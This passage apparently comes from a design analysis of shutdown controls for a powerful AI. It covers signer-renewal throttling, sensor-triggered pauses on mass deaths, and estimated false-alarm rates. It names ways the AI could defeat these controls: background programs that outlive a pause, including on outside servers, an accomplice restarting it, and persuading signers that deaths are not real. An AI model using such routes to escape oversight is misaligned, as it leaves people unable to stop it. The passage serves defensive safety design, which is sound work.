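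Based on the earlier figures, absences and network outages would each stop a renewal about once every three years, so the system would throttle by mistake roughly every 18 months. That is tolerable if essential services have a backup. Staff can restore normal speed once five signers respond.

False pauses would be rarer, about one every 30 years. Programs that the AI started earlier could keep running during a pause, so staff would need a list of them and a way to stop them separately. If the staff had died, the programs would continue until the power went off, and any running on other companies' servers would continue even then.

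For the full shutdown, the operator uses the corrected million-death condition. The three sensor systems should have separate owners, networks and power supplies. If false pauses lasted a week and were independent of false sensor readings, the two would coincide less than once in 200,000 years. But if one in ten of the long outages also misled two of the sensor systems, a false shutdown would happen about once every 300 years. The controllers therefore cut the power but do not erase the weights.

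The sensors may also disagree after a real catastrophe, particularly in a country that registers deaths slowly. The AI would then stay paused, which is much safer than leaving it running, although an accomplice with access to the data centres might restart it.

A catastrophe could also kill a million people but spare the signers. If the sensors agree while renewals are still arriving, the controllers pause the AI unless five signers reject the alarm within a fixed time. This rule gives living people the final decision, so the rule fails if the AI has convinced five of them that the deaths are not real.
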